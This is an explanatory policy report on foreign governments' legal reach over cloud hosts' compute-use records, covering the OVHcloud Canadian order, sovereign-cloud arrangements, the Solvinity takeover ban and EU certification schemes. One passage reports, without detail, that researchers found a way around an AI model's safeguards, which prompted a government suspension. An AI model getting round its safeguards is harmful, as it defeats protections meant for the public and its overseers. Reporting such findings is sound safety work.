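The provider must then hand over as little as the order allows. It must also tell the customer before doing so, unless the request is for law enforcement and must stay secret to be effective. It may ask a national authority whether the conditions are met, which could give a European government early warning of a demand for compute records.

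Courts have not yet settled whether Article 32 covers a host's own bills and allocation logs as well as the data its customers upload, though the term "non-personal data" is broad enough to include both. To rely on Article 32, the host must also show a conflict with another EU or national law, such as trade secret protection. And if the Frankfurt subsidiary routinely sends its usage records to US headquarters, the US government can demand that copy, which Article 32 doesn't protect because it is held outside the EU.

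Some countries have older and stricter laws, such as a 1968 French statute that prohibits French companies and citizens from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities outside official channels. France strengthened the system in 2022. OVHcloud relied on the statute when Canadian police asked for its records.

### From Microsoft in Ireland to OVHcloud in Canada

In 2013, Microsoft received a US warrant in a drug investigation for a customer's emails, which it stored in Ireland. Microsoft challenged the warrant, and an appeals court ruled for the company in 2016, before Congress changed the law. But Microsoft had handed over the customer's account information, which it kept in the United States, without objection. Of the data in that case, the account information most resembles a compute-use record.

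The Canadian case is a closer match because the police wanted only subscriber information and metadata. On 19 April 2024, the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order, which requires a company to give the police documents or data it possesses or controls. The order covered OVHcloud's French parent and its Canadian subsidiary. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police wanted records connected with four internet addresses on servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. In *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands describes the case as a national security investigation in which OVHcloud was not a suspect.

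OVHcloud answered that the Canadian company did not control the data and that French law prohibited the parent from handing it over. The French economy ministry supported OVHcloud, warning in letters in May 2024 and January 2025 that direct disclosure would be illegal, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. Those responsible for such disclosure faced up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000. The French justice ministry offered to speed up a request through official channels, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data.

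The Canadian police still wanted direct disclosure, and on 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. According to the Canadian lawyer's summary, she found that the subsidiary had enough of a connection with the records to "possess or control" them, partly because it had once helped the police with an address hosted in Germany. She also found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada through its data centres there and a website that presented OVHcloud as a single global business. She accepted that the French statute applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, because France rarely enforces it. She held that the treaty route was optional and that Canada's national security interest outweighed respect for French law.

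The lawyer thinks the ruling is badly wrong. The idea of a virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about the classified-ads site Craigslist, which, unlike OVHcloud, had already agreed to obey a Canadian order. The lawyer also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that passing on a request as a favour doesn't prove that it does. After this ruling, a cautious subsidiary might refuse to help the police with an affiliate's records. The argument about control seems strong, but a verifier has to plan for what courts actually do, so it would be sensible to ask each of a host's subsidiaries whether it has ever obtained an affiliate's records for the police.

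The court set a deadline of 27 October 2025, and OVHcloud applied to the Ontario Superior Court for a review and a suspension of the order. The outcome of that application is unclear. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with a production order and with obstruction of justice. Boero (2026), in *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud*, described this as a threat of prosecution, but the company says the authorities have filed charges. OVHcloud says it will contest them and that France would process a treaty request within weeks. The charges are the latest known stage of the case.

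Canadian courts do not all agree on how far their orders reach abroad. The blogger Dissent (2018) reported in *Extra-Territorial Production Orders* that a Newfoundland judge refused to issue an order for data stored in the United States and openly disagreed with the Craigslist decision. Parliament may also expand what investigators can obtain. Clubic's *Après le Royaume-Uni, les Big tech s'attaquent au Canada* describes Bill C-22, which passed the House of Commons in June 2026 and is now before the Senate. The bill could require some providers to keep metadata for up to six months and let a minister order online services to build tools for extracting information that investigators already have the right to see.

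### How courts weigh the conflict

After the September 2025 ruling, OVHcloud risked punishment in France if it obeyed the Canadian order and in Canada if it did not. Judges do not usually withdraw an order because of such a conflict. In a 1987 case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that the same French blocking statute did not stop American courts from ordering a company to produce evidence.

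The Court said judges should consider, among other things, how important the information is, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and which country's interests would suffer more. By these standards, a court would be more likely to order a host to disclose one customer's chip-hours than its complete logs. A working treaty route should help the host, although it did not help OVHcloud in Ontario.

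Judges also look at whether the foreign state actually punishes people for complying. France has convicted at least one person under the blocking statute, a lawyer fined €10,000 in a case that ended in 2007. Prosecuting a company that obeyed a foreign order might make the next company's objection more believable, which gives states an awkward incentive to prosecute.

A US appeals court was similarly firm in 2019 with three Chinese banks that refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions violations. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through the treaty between the two countries. The court upheld fines of $50,000 a day for each bank, partly because China had a poor record of answering treaty requests. A Chinese cloud company with business in the United States could also have to choose between breaking Chinese law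 and paying fines.

Quebec's courts have also been strict about production orders. According to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*, refusing one may be an offence in Canada even if obeying it would break another country's law.

Foreign law has more influence when a court can accommodate it with little harm to the case. In an Ontario civil case, judges allowed the carmaker BMW to black out personal data protected by the GDPR, according to *International Comity Prevails* (2024), by BMW's lawyers at Fasken. The blacked-out data was irrelevant to the lawsuit, so the other side lost little. A host could ask for similar treatment of engineers' names in a usage log. It would have a harder time removing the customer's name or the number of chips if investigators were seeking that information.

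A company may also resist orders from the verifier itself. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about a mass shooter's use of ChatGPT, and in September the commissioner ordered the company to produce it. By the end of October, OpenAI had gone to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A reporting scheme that depends on such orders needs to allow time for litigation.

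### An example of an exposure register

Suppose the Frankfurt host has an American parent, a Canadian sister company and a support contractor in China, and an EU authority wants to check its report. The verifier could record the results of the procedure like this:

| Party | Foreign state | Records within reach | Strength of the legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | United States | The Frankfurt usage records, if the parent controls them | Clear statute; control depends on the facts |
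| Chip supplier | United States | The supplier's own readings and any customer information it collected for export licensing | Clear, but the host may not know what the supplier keeps |
| Sister company | Canada | Possibly the Frankfurt records, if it has helped the police with affiliates' data before | One contested ruling |
| Support contractor | China | Any logs its staff can open | Broad statute; little public evidence of how agencies use it |

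The last column separates clear powers from speculative ones. If the verifier counted every theoretical claim equally, almost every large host would look fully exposed to every state. The register would also show which risks are easy to remove. The host could cut off the Chinese contractor's access to usage logs in an afternoon, but it could not so easily separate from its American parent. Ownership arrangements such as sovereign clouds are meant to address that harder problem.

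A host's exposure to foreign legal process will rarely fall to zero. Bernier (2026), in *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty*, quotes the Canadian government's view that complete digital sovereignty is impossible, and suggests that managing foreign access is more realistic than blocking it. For a verifier, this probably means ranking the states and spending most effort on those that have both a clear power to compel the host and a reason to care about the customer.

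### The dispute over US reach

The US government thinks its allies exaggerate the danger of the CLOUD Act. Reuters, which saw the cable, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to American diplomats on 23 November 2026 telling them to defend the law. According to the Hindustan Times, Rubio wrote that misconceptions about the law were leading governments to exclude American companies from sensitive projects. The cable named France's SecNumCloud certification, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and recent discussions in Malaysia. Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with their host governments.

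The cable's main legal argument is that US requests are subject to Justice Department oversight, judicial review and other safeguards. Rubio contrasted this with China, where he said companies must hand over data "without any effective appeal rights or due process". The contrast is fair as a description of the written law. US law sets separate standards for different kinds of data, and companies can and do challenge orders in open court.

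But the argument is stronger for a customer's content than for compute records. A prosecutor can subpoena a customer's name and payment details without a judge's approval, and a judge may become involved only if the host objects. The special motion for conflicts with foreign law does not apply. A European government could therefore accept everything in the cable and still worry about usage metadata.

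The European Commission told Reuters that its proposed law balances technological sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners, as Biometric Update reports. The proposal would make it harder for American companies to win the most sensitive government work, but it would not exclude them all. Mathilde Velliet, a researcher on geopolitics, told Reuters that the American campaign could worsen European worries by reinforcing the impression that US technology companies and the Trump administration are close. European critics also object that the United States can change the CLOUD Act's safeguards without asking anyone in Europe, and the cable does not really answer this objection.

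Published figures support the American view that demands for foreign companies' data are rare. AWS has reported no case since 2020 of giving the US government *content* that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. That is consistent with what the US cloud companies told the French parliamentary inquiry.

These figures can't rule out demands for compute records. AWS's published figure covers content but not bills or allocation logs. National-security demands appear only in broad ranges, and one directive can cover many accounts, so a small number of demands could affect many customers. The figures also come from years when few governments asked hosts for detailed reports on AI training. If such reports became common and the underlying records revealed what a rival country's AI companies were doing, intelligence agencies might want those records more than an ordinary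 company's files.

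## What sovereign-cloud arrangements remove and what they leave

A host can try to avoid foreign orders by changing its owner, its staff, its software or the law that applies to its building. Most sovereign clouds change only one or two of these. The main options are:

- A foreign company sets up a local subsidiary with its own staff and managers.
- A local company runs foreign technology under licence.
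- A locally owned provider runs its own service but has subsidiaries abroad.
- In a data embassy, a state agrees that another state's law will govern certain records on its soil.

The table shows what each arrangement probably means for a compute-use report. Some entries are inferences, because providers publish little about the software that produces their usage logs.

| Arrangement | Who holds the usage records | Whom a foreign state could compel | Who can change the logging software | Who can cut off updates or service |
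|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local subsidiary of a foreign company | The subsidiary, and perhaps the group's billing companies | The parent, and through it the subsidiary | The group's engineers write it; local staff run it | The parent, or its home state through the parent |
| Local operator with licensed technology | The operator | The licensor, for whatever data it receives | The licensor writes it; the operator decides whether to install it | The licensor can stop updates but not, by itself, the service |
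| Locally owned provider with foreign subsidiaries | The provider, and any subsidiary with access | The subsidiary, and sometimes the parent through it | Usually the provider | The provider; foreign states can put pressure on its subsidiaries and suppliers |
| Data embassy | Whichever company runs the site | The operator, its parent or its staff | Depends on the operator | The operator, its home state, and the state that controls the land and power supply |

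None of these arrangements removes the host's dependence on its chip supplier. A European host with Nvidia chips still relies on Nvidia's drivers and firmware, so its utilisation readings may depend on American software even if its billing system does not.

### A separate subsidiary

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a German parent company and its three German subsidiaries run it. One subsidiary owns and operates the infrastructure, another employs the staff, and the third holds the digital certificates that the service uses to prove its identity. Only EU residents working in the EU control day-to-day operations, and AWS plans to gradually shift this work to EU citizens.

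The sovereign cloud's managers have closer ties to the rest of Amazon than its staff do. The five-member advisory board has a legal duty to act in the sovereign cloud's interest, but AWS lists only two members as independent of Amazon. One of the two managing directors, whose responsibilities there include compliance, also leads AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe.

AWS says its sovereign cloud has its own billing and metering systems, and InfoQ (2026) reported that the billing systems stay within the EU. If nobody at Amazon's headquarters can log in to them, the parent company has a better argument in US courts that it doesn't control the records.

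But AWS's most specific promise about access covers customer content and "customer-created metadata", such as permissions, labels and configurations. AWS itself creates the invoices and records of chip-hours, so they seem to fall outside both categories. EU customers also contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, which is not one of the four German companies and may need billing information. A verifier should ask AWS to state in writing which usage data leaves the sovereign cloud and who receives it.

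Who writes the metering software also matters. Amazon promises in *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe* that authorised EU-resident employees will have independent access to a copy of the source code. That should help them keep the service running in a crisis, but engineers elsewhere in Amazon may still write the updates. An update could change how the system counts an hour, by mistake or on purpose, and the German staff would have to notice. It would be useful to know whether they review metering code changes before installing them.

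### Does ownership still matter?

AWS argues that it can respond to a legal demand only where it is technically able to. Several of its main services give its employees no technical means to see customers' data, and the sovereign cloud's staff learn to handle demands that may conflict with EU law. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored presentation by an AWS executive, divides sovereignty into two parts, neither of which has much to do with who owns the cloud provider. Data sovereignty is about where data is and who can access it. Operational sovereignty is about whether customers can understand how the cloud operates and whether it can keep working during a disruption.

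Critics think ownership is the main problem. A law-firm article on Mondaq argues that technical measures cannot make an American company pass a test of foreign control, because US law applies to the company wherever it stores data. InfoQ reported that significant doubts remain about whether AWS's separate structure can protect against US government requests.

Microsoft refused to give the French Senate a guarantee about public-sector data, which supports part of the critics' argument. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* dates the hearing to 10 June 2025. Heise reported that the senators asked about data Microsoft receives through UGAP, a purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public services.

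ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that the company also said it would challenge a US demand for European data. Microsoft would therefore comply only if its challenge failed. The testimony is good evidence of what an American company thinks the law can make it do, but it does not show that US authorities often make such demands.

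AWS's technical argument is fairly strong for customer content but much weaker for bills and allocation logs, which the host must be able to read. Separate management only partly solves this. AWS uses a GmbH, a German company type whose owners can normally give its managing directors binding instructions, but not instructions to break the law. If Amazon told the German managers to hand over records of a customer's chip-hours, the outcome could depend on whether EU law prohibited the transfer. Courts have not settled that question for non-personal records.

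The Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* also criticises the focus on location, arguing that governments should judge clouds by criteria that verifiably improve security and that policy debates often focus on what providers can see instead of what attackers can steal. This is a reasonable objection to treating a local cloud as automatically safer, since a foreign intelligence agency could steal usage logs from a small, poorly secured local host without any court order. A verifier should therefore assess security and ownership separately.

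### A local operator with American technology

France has two prominent examples of this arrangement. S3NS, a Thales company, runs Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* reports that Thales also plans to work with Google on a sovereign cloud for Germany.

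This arrangement removes the foreign parent. If only S3NS holds a customer's usage records, and Google has neither a right to them nor a practical way to get them, a US order to Google should not reach them. But Google could still have to disclose anything it receives from S3NS, which might include material such as error reports and support requests. If the licence fee depended on customers' compute use, Google might also receive something close to a compute-use report every month. These are inferences about licensing in general, and Google's contract with S3NS would show what it actually gets.

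The operator also depends on the licensor's software. If a US order stopped Google from supplying updates, S3NS could presumably keep running the version it had, but unpatched security flaws would accumulate. It is unclear how long a large cloud could safely run this way. The strictest level of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would address this by barring foreign companies from effectively controlling the software's design or maintenance, as Mondaq explains.

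Foreign control of software can matter even when the software handles little confidential data. In February 2026, Switzerland's justice minister reportedly blocked plans to use AWS for parts of the national electronic identity system that would have helped establish whether a person's credentials were still valid, as Biometric Update notes. Compute verifiers similarly rely on metering software to know how many hours a customer used.

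### Local ownership and the Solvinity case

A locally owned provider has no foreign parent that a court could order to produce its records, but a foreign court may still reach it through a subsidiary, as the Ontario court did with OVHcloud.

Exposure through a foreign subsidiary is probably easier to reduce than exposure through a foreign parent, because a subsidiary cannot normally give its parent orders. The provider can deny foreign staff access to its domestic usage logs and refuse their informal requests for records. The proposed EU law would require effective separation between a European parent and its subsidiaries outside the EU from the second of its four levels upward.

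A provider's owners can also sell it. Solvinity, the cloud company behind the Dutch login system DigiD, was originally Dutch but already British-owned when the American company Kyndryl tried to buy it, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet verbiedt overname Solvinity door Amerikaans Kyndryl* (2026). Its majority shareholder was a Luxembourg company, Host Lux. A verifier that relied on Solvinity's Dutch address would have missed the British and Luxembourg connections.

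Kyndryl notified the Dutch authorities of its planned purchase of Solvinity in November 2025. Officials discussed extra safeguards for data security, control and continuity with both companies, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts prohibited the deal on 25 May 2026, after learning that the companies seemed about to complete it. According to Houthoff's *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026), one reason was that US law could require a company to hand over information stored abroad. Kyndryl maintained that Dutch data would be safe.

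In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), Aerdts told parliament that the investment review treated all countries alike. Techzine's *The Netherlands blocks Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity* found no sign of a reason for the ban other than Kyndryl's nationality. Both can be right, because the legal test applied to buyers from any country, but the finding that US law tied Kyndryl to the United States could apply to almost any American buyer.

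Solvinity and Host Lux challenged the ban. On 14 July, the Rotterdam District Court refused to suspend it but told Aerdts to consider milder measures, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*. The judge suggested fully encrypting the data and giving the key to the government or a third party. Doing so could protect government files but not Solvinity's own usage records.

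Aerdts upheld the ban on 13 October after further research and a new review of the facts, according to 1848.nl's *Afronding bezwaarprocedure voorgenomen overname van Solvinity* (2026). Kyndryl said it would respect the decision, according to Cybernews' *Dutch government delivers final blow to Kyndryl's Solvinity acquisition*, but told US regulators in November that related proceedings were continuing. Critics of the deal had worried that US authorities might seek DigiD data and that the service might be cut off. No public evidence shows that US authorities ever sought the data.

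The Dutch authorities distinguished between building a data centre and controlling one. A consortium led by Kyndryl is building two data centres for the Ministry of Defence, which will own them outright once they are finished. Kyndryl argued that this work already gave it influence over Dutch telecommunications, so buying Solvinity would change nothing. The screening authority and the judge disagreed. A verifier could likewise treat a foreign builder that has left the site as less of a concern than a foreign company that still operates it.

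The Netherlands could not quickly replace Solvinity either. In a separate case in May, a judge found that a responsible move to another provider would take six to eight months, and the existing contract runs until August 2028. A sale could therefore change a host's exposure in a day, while its customers could need many months to move. A reporting scheme could require hosts to announce planned changes of ownership.

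### Data embassies

Data embassies are meant to change the law that applies to a building. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Monaco also has one in Luxembourg, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 is trying to persuade governments to use similar sites, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

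Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial AI and cloud services in a draft Global AI Hub Law, on which its communications regulator, CST, consulted from 14 April to 14 May 2025. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* describes the draft as letting operators of foreign computer systems answer only to their home countries' laws and forbidding the Saudi state to intrude. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law when CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* described it, and there was still no sign of enactment in December 2026, so a host in Saudi Arabia cannot rely on it yet.

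Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law provides for private hubs for foreign governments' own data and services, and extended and virtual hubs for large AI and cloud companies. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that private and extended hubs need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. A virtual hub needs only Saudi approval of the foreign state whose law will apply.

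In a virtual hub, that foreign law would cover *customer content* but might not cover the host's own bills and allocation logs, which could then remain under Saudi law. The agreements for the other two types could cover "data and services" more broadly, so a state that wanted to protect compute records could name them in the agreement.

The protection would also have limits. According to Reed Smith, the draft includes wording about Saudi Arabia's "safety, national security, and sovereignty", which the government might invoke in a dispute. The privileges last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. An agreement on compute reporting would need to state what happens to the logs once the privileges end.

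Even a data embassy that worked as intended would not change the nationality of the company running it. Suppose an American host operated a data embassy in Saudi Arabia under French law. Saudi Arabia would have promised not to demand the site's records, but the United States could still order the company to produce them. A French verifier might find the site easier to inspect, while a verifier working for Saudi Arabia might need French permission to inspect it. These consequences are inferences, as no known data embassy hosts a compute-reporting scheme.

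### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government banned foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide.

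The government was worried about a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. The group was made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow.

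The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes the suspension as a real example of a "kill switch", a foreign state's power to shut off a digital service. The council thinks a large or lasting shutdown of ordinary cloud hosting is unlikely, but still considers the risk concrete. It also cites Adobe's 2019 decision to suspend services in Venezuela after a US executive order.

The case shows that an order can take effect immediately and affect far more people than it names, but it is not evidence that a state has stopped a cloud host from keeping or reporting usage records. The order applied to two models, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. A European-owned cloud would probably not have helped customers who wanted those two models, because Anthropic controlled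 access to them.

In a compute-use report, a similar suspension might appear as a sudden fall in inference hours. The verifier could check the dates against the public announcement. If the order were secret, the fall might look like missing records or an undeclared change in how the chips were used.

The order's focus on nationality also points to a possible weakness in local staffing. Employing only EU residents should make it harder for the United States to get records from a sovereign cloud's staff. But if a future export order banned foreign nationals from receiving American cloud software, it would affect those employees. AWS's copy of the source code might help them keep the service running, but such an order could still stop Amazon's American engineers from sending them security fixes.

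## What cloud certificates show about foreign control

A cloud certificate can save a verifier some of the work of reading every share register and support contract behind a host, because an auditor or government agency has already examined the service. But certification schemes treat foreign legal exposure differently. Some require the provider to disclose it, some score it, and some exclude providers with too much of it. Two hosts can therefore both advertise a government-backed certificate even though one has an American parent and the other would lose its certificate if an American company bought it.

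### Disclosing, scoring and excluding

Germany's Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5), published by the federal cybersecurity office, BSI, is mostly about security. It does not limit foreign ownership, but it requires providers to disclose where they process data, which jurisdictions they are subject to and how they handle government requests for data. Their lawyers must assess each request, and providers must inform the affected customer, unless the law forbids it, and release only the data the request covers.

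An independent auditor then examines the provider's description and its controls. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of several months. A C5 report does not indicate that a host is free of foreign control, since AWS, Microsoft and Google all have one. It is still a useful starting point for an exposure register, because the host had to name its jurisdictions in a document that an auditor checked. Many existing reports use the 2020 edition, but BSI published a draft successor for comment in 2025, so it is worth checking which edition the auditor applied.

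The European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 to score bidders in a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. In April 2026 the Commission chose four consortia made up mostly of European providers, according to Digital-Magazin's *Cloud*. In version 1.2.1 of the framework, a bidder's total score is a weighted average across eight objectives. Supply chain counts for 20%; strategy, operations and technology for 15% each; law and jurisdiction, data and AI, and security and compliance for 10% each; and environmental sustainability for 5%.

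A host that earns half marks on law and jurisdiction and full marks on everything else scores 95%. So does a host that earns three-quarters of the marks on supply chain and full marks on everything else, but a foreign court is more likely to reach the first host's usage records. The framework also grades each objective from 0 to 4 and lets the buyer set minimum grades, which limits how far a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. A verifier should still ask for the separate grades, because the total includes marks for things like efficient cooling, which don't keep chip-hour records from a foreign court.

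France's SecNumCloud excludes providers with too much non-EU ownership. The latest known version is 3.2, which the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published in March 2022. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the capital or voting rights, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. They also cannot veto the company's decisions or appoint most of its board. The Frankfurt host with an American parent would not qualify because of its ownership.

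These limits apply to the provider's owners, not to the origin of its technology, so S3NS could obtain the certificate in December 2025 for a service that runs on Google's software. SecNumCloud handles foreign suppliers through technical separation. A non-EU supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, or "technical data" that contains information about customers, such as infrastructure logs and the identities of users and administrators. The provider must also keep technical data in the EU. Among existing schemes, this probably comes closest to protecting the records behind a compute-use report. However, ANSSI's examples of technical data do not include invoices, so a verifier would have to ask whether the assessors looked at those.

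### How the EU's own scheme lost its ownership rules

The EU has been trying to replace national cloud certificates with a single one, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft in December 2020, with three assurance levels called basic, substantial and high.

That draft dealt with foreign law mostly through disclosure. In 2022, with strong French support, new drafts required providers at the highest level to be headquartered in the EU and free of non-EU control. Several governments, including the Dutch and Irish, opposed the change, as did American cloud companies. A 2023 draft confined the ownership rules to a new top tier. A March 2024 draft dropped them and went back to requiring only that providers disclose where they keep data and which laws apply to it. Airbus, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and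 other European companies urged governments to reject that version. The governments never agreed on any of the drafts.

In June 2026 the European Commission moved the ownership question into a separate proposed law, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which includes sovereignty rules for cloud services bought by public bodies. The Commission argues in the proposal that cybersecurity certification suits technical criteria but not wider concerns about sovereignty. It also confirms that the EU has not yet adopted EUCS and says work on the scheme will resume.

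No host can hold an EUCS certificate yet. A provider that claims to be "EUCS-ready" has compared itself with a draft. A verifier would need to know which draft, because a 2023 draft and the March 2024 draft lead to opposite conclusions about foreign ownership.

### The four proposed levels

The Cloud and AI Development Act would create four Union assurance levels. Public bodies would have to buy services at level 1 or above, and activities that matter for public order would need level 2, 3 or 4. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). These are the ones that bear most on foreign control:

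| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the service | The provider | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |
| Provider under foreign control | Allowed, with one condition | Allowed if it shows preventive measures | Excluded, unless it comes from an associated country | Excluded |
| Staff | No general rule on location | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
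| Technical support | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents | Only from within the EU, by EU residents |
| Foreign software | No general limit | Allowed, with code audits of security-relevant parts and a plan to switch | As for level 2 | No foreign control over its design or maintenance |

Level 1 excludes providers whose home state requires them to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has such a rule, so level 1 would probably exclude Chinese-controlled providers, though the text does not name any country. American providers could reach level 1 fairly easily by keeping their machines and customer data in Europe.

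At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must have legal, technical and organisational measures that prevent four things:

- The foreign owner or state uses its control to restrict the provider's ability to deliver the service.
- The foreign owner or state gets access to customer data.
- The foreign owner or state disrupts the service or makes it worse.
- Foreign control obliges the provider to apply another country's sanctions or embargoes, unless EU or national law accepts them.

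A foreign-controlled provider can't qualify for level 4, however good its protections against foreign interference are, so a level 4 certificate would mean that the auditor found no foreign control. A verifier who sees a level 2 certificate knows that an auditor found those protections adequate, but not whether the host has a foreign parent.

*Cloud* reports that the Commission expects about 70% of government data to need only level 1, 20% to need level 2 and 9% to need level 3. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* puts the estimate for level 4 at 1% of public services. A host with mostly commercial customers might have little reason to seek anything above level 1.

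### From self-assessment to recognition

For level 1, the provider would assess itself and publish a statement that it meets the criteria. A national authority would then check the statement and the evidence. Small and medium-sized companies could skip that check, and other EU countries would have to recognise their statements automatically.

This exception could matter for AI computing. The EU generally counts an independent company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, a host with €50 million in turnover could rent out 25 million chip-hours a year, or about 2,900 chips running around the clock. A host of that size could have a level 1 certificate that no outsider had checked. A subsidiary of a large American group would not qualify,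 because the EU counts the group's staff and turnover too.

For levels 2 to 4, the provider would choose and pay an outside auditor. The auditor could not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would give a positive or negative opinion and explain anything it could not examine. The provider would send a positive opinion and its evidence to the authority in the country of its main establishment, which would have 60 days to assess them. Authorities in other EU countries would then have another 60 days to object. If the authorities could not settle a dispute, the Commission could decide.

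An audited provider would have to submit its audit report for review every year, to the same auditor or a different one. The reviewer could confirm, update or revoke the report, and the provider would have to give notice of important changes between reviews. The proposal has no equivalent annual review for level 1. The Commission would list all recognised services in a public database and keep any revocation visible for five years. This would help a verifier check whether a certificate was valid during the period a compute-use report covers, not only whether it is valid now.

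The provider's choice of auditor and home country could still affect the result. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law warn of "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development* (2026). They want accredited auditors and common EU standards. This seems sensible, since level 2 depends mainly on whether a set of measures prevents foreign access, and auditors could reasonably disagree about how much proof that needs.

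### What an auditor would look at

The proposal uses the definition of control in the EU's law on defence funding, which is the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Unlike SecNumCloud, the proposal sets no limit on foreign shareholdings. The auditor would have to judge from several kinds of evidence whether a foreign company or state has decisive influence.

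The European Commission's list of evidence starts with ownership. The provider should name everyone who holds at least 5% of its capital or votes, directly or indirectly, and trace larger shareholders up to their ultimate owners. It should also name shareholders with special rights, such as the right to veto a transfer of shares. The auditor should then look at who appoints the board and who can impose or block a strategic decision. The 5% figure is a threshold for disclosure, not a limit on holdings. An American fund with 6% and no special rights would appear in the file but would probably not control the provider.

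Control can also come through contracts and debt. The auditor should ask about very long supply agreements that give another company about as much control as ownership would, and about lenders who could extract concessions on strategic matters. This could matter for AI hosts, which often borrow to buy expensive chips. A host with only European shareholders might still depend so heavily on an American supplier's credit that the auditor must consider whether the supplier controls it. The proposal does not discuss AI chip finance, so this is an inference from the list of evidence.

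For evidence on access to customer data, the auditor should also examine access logs, the accounts of staff with special privileges, rules for technical support and diagrams showing where data goes. A foreign-controlled provider would have to show that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data. It would also have to record every such request, show that it would inform the public body concerned and confirm that it had refused.

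A cautious auditor might find that few subsidiaries of American companies meet this demanding standard, especially for records that the host has to read, such as bills and allocation logs. A US secrecy order may also prevent the host from keeping a promise to inform the customer. If the order went to the parent, the European subsidiary could honestly record no requests even though one had been made.

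The annexes also cover the problem OVHcloud had in Canada. To check that a European provider is separate from a foreign subsidiary, the auditor should verify that the subsidiary has no access to customer data or privileged accounts, and no authority to tell staff in Europe to disclose data. The subsidiary should pass any foreign government request to the European company for a legal assessment. If OVHcloud had held such a certificate, it would have had better evidence that its Canadian company did not control the French records. But the Ontario judge also relied on the French parent's own "virtual presence" in Canada, and separating the subsidiary would not have answered that argument.

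The whole list of evidence is indicative. An auditor "should" request the documents on it and may ask for more, so a verifier needs to see what that auditor examined.

### The exception for associated countries

At level 3, the Commission could allow audits of providers controlled from approved countries. Article 18 of the proposal sets out the procedure, although the annex cites it as Article 19. To be approved, a country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It could not have powers that conflict with the Data Act's rules on foreign access to non-personal data. It also could not have measures to make a provider disrupt its service, follow sanctions that European law does not accept, or withhold advanced technology. It would have to keep its own cloud market open and give European providers equal access to public contracts.

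Even with approval, each host from that country would have to show much the same preventive measures as at level 2.

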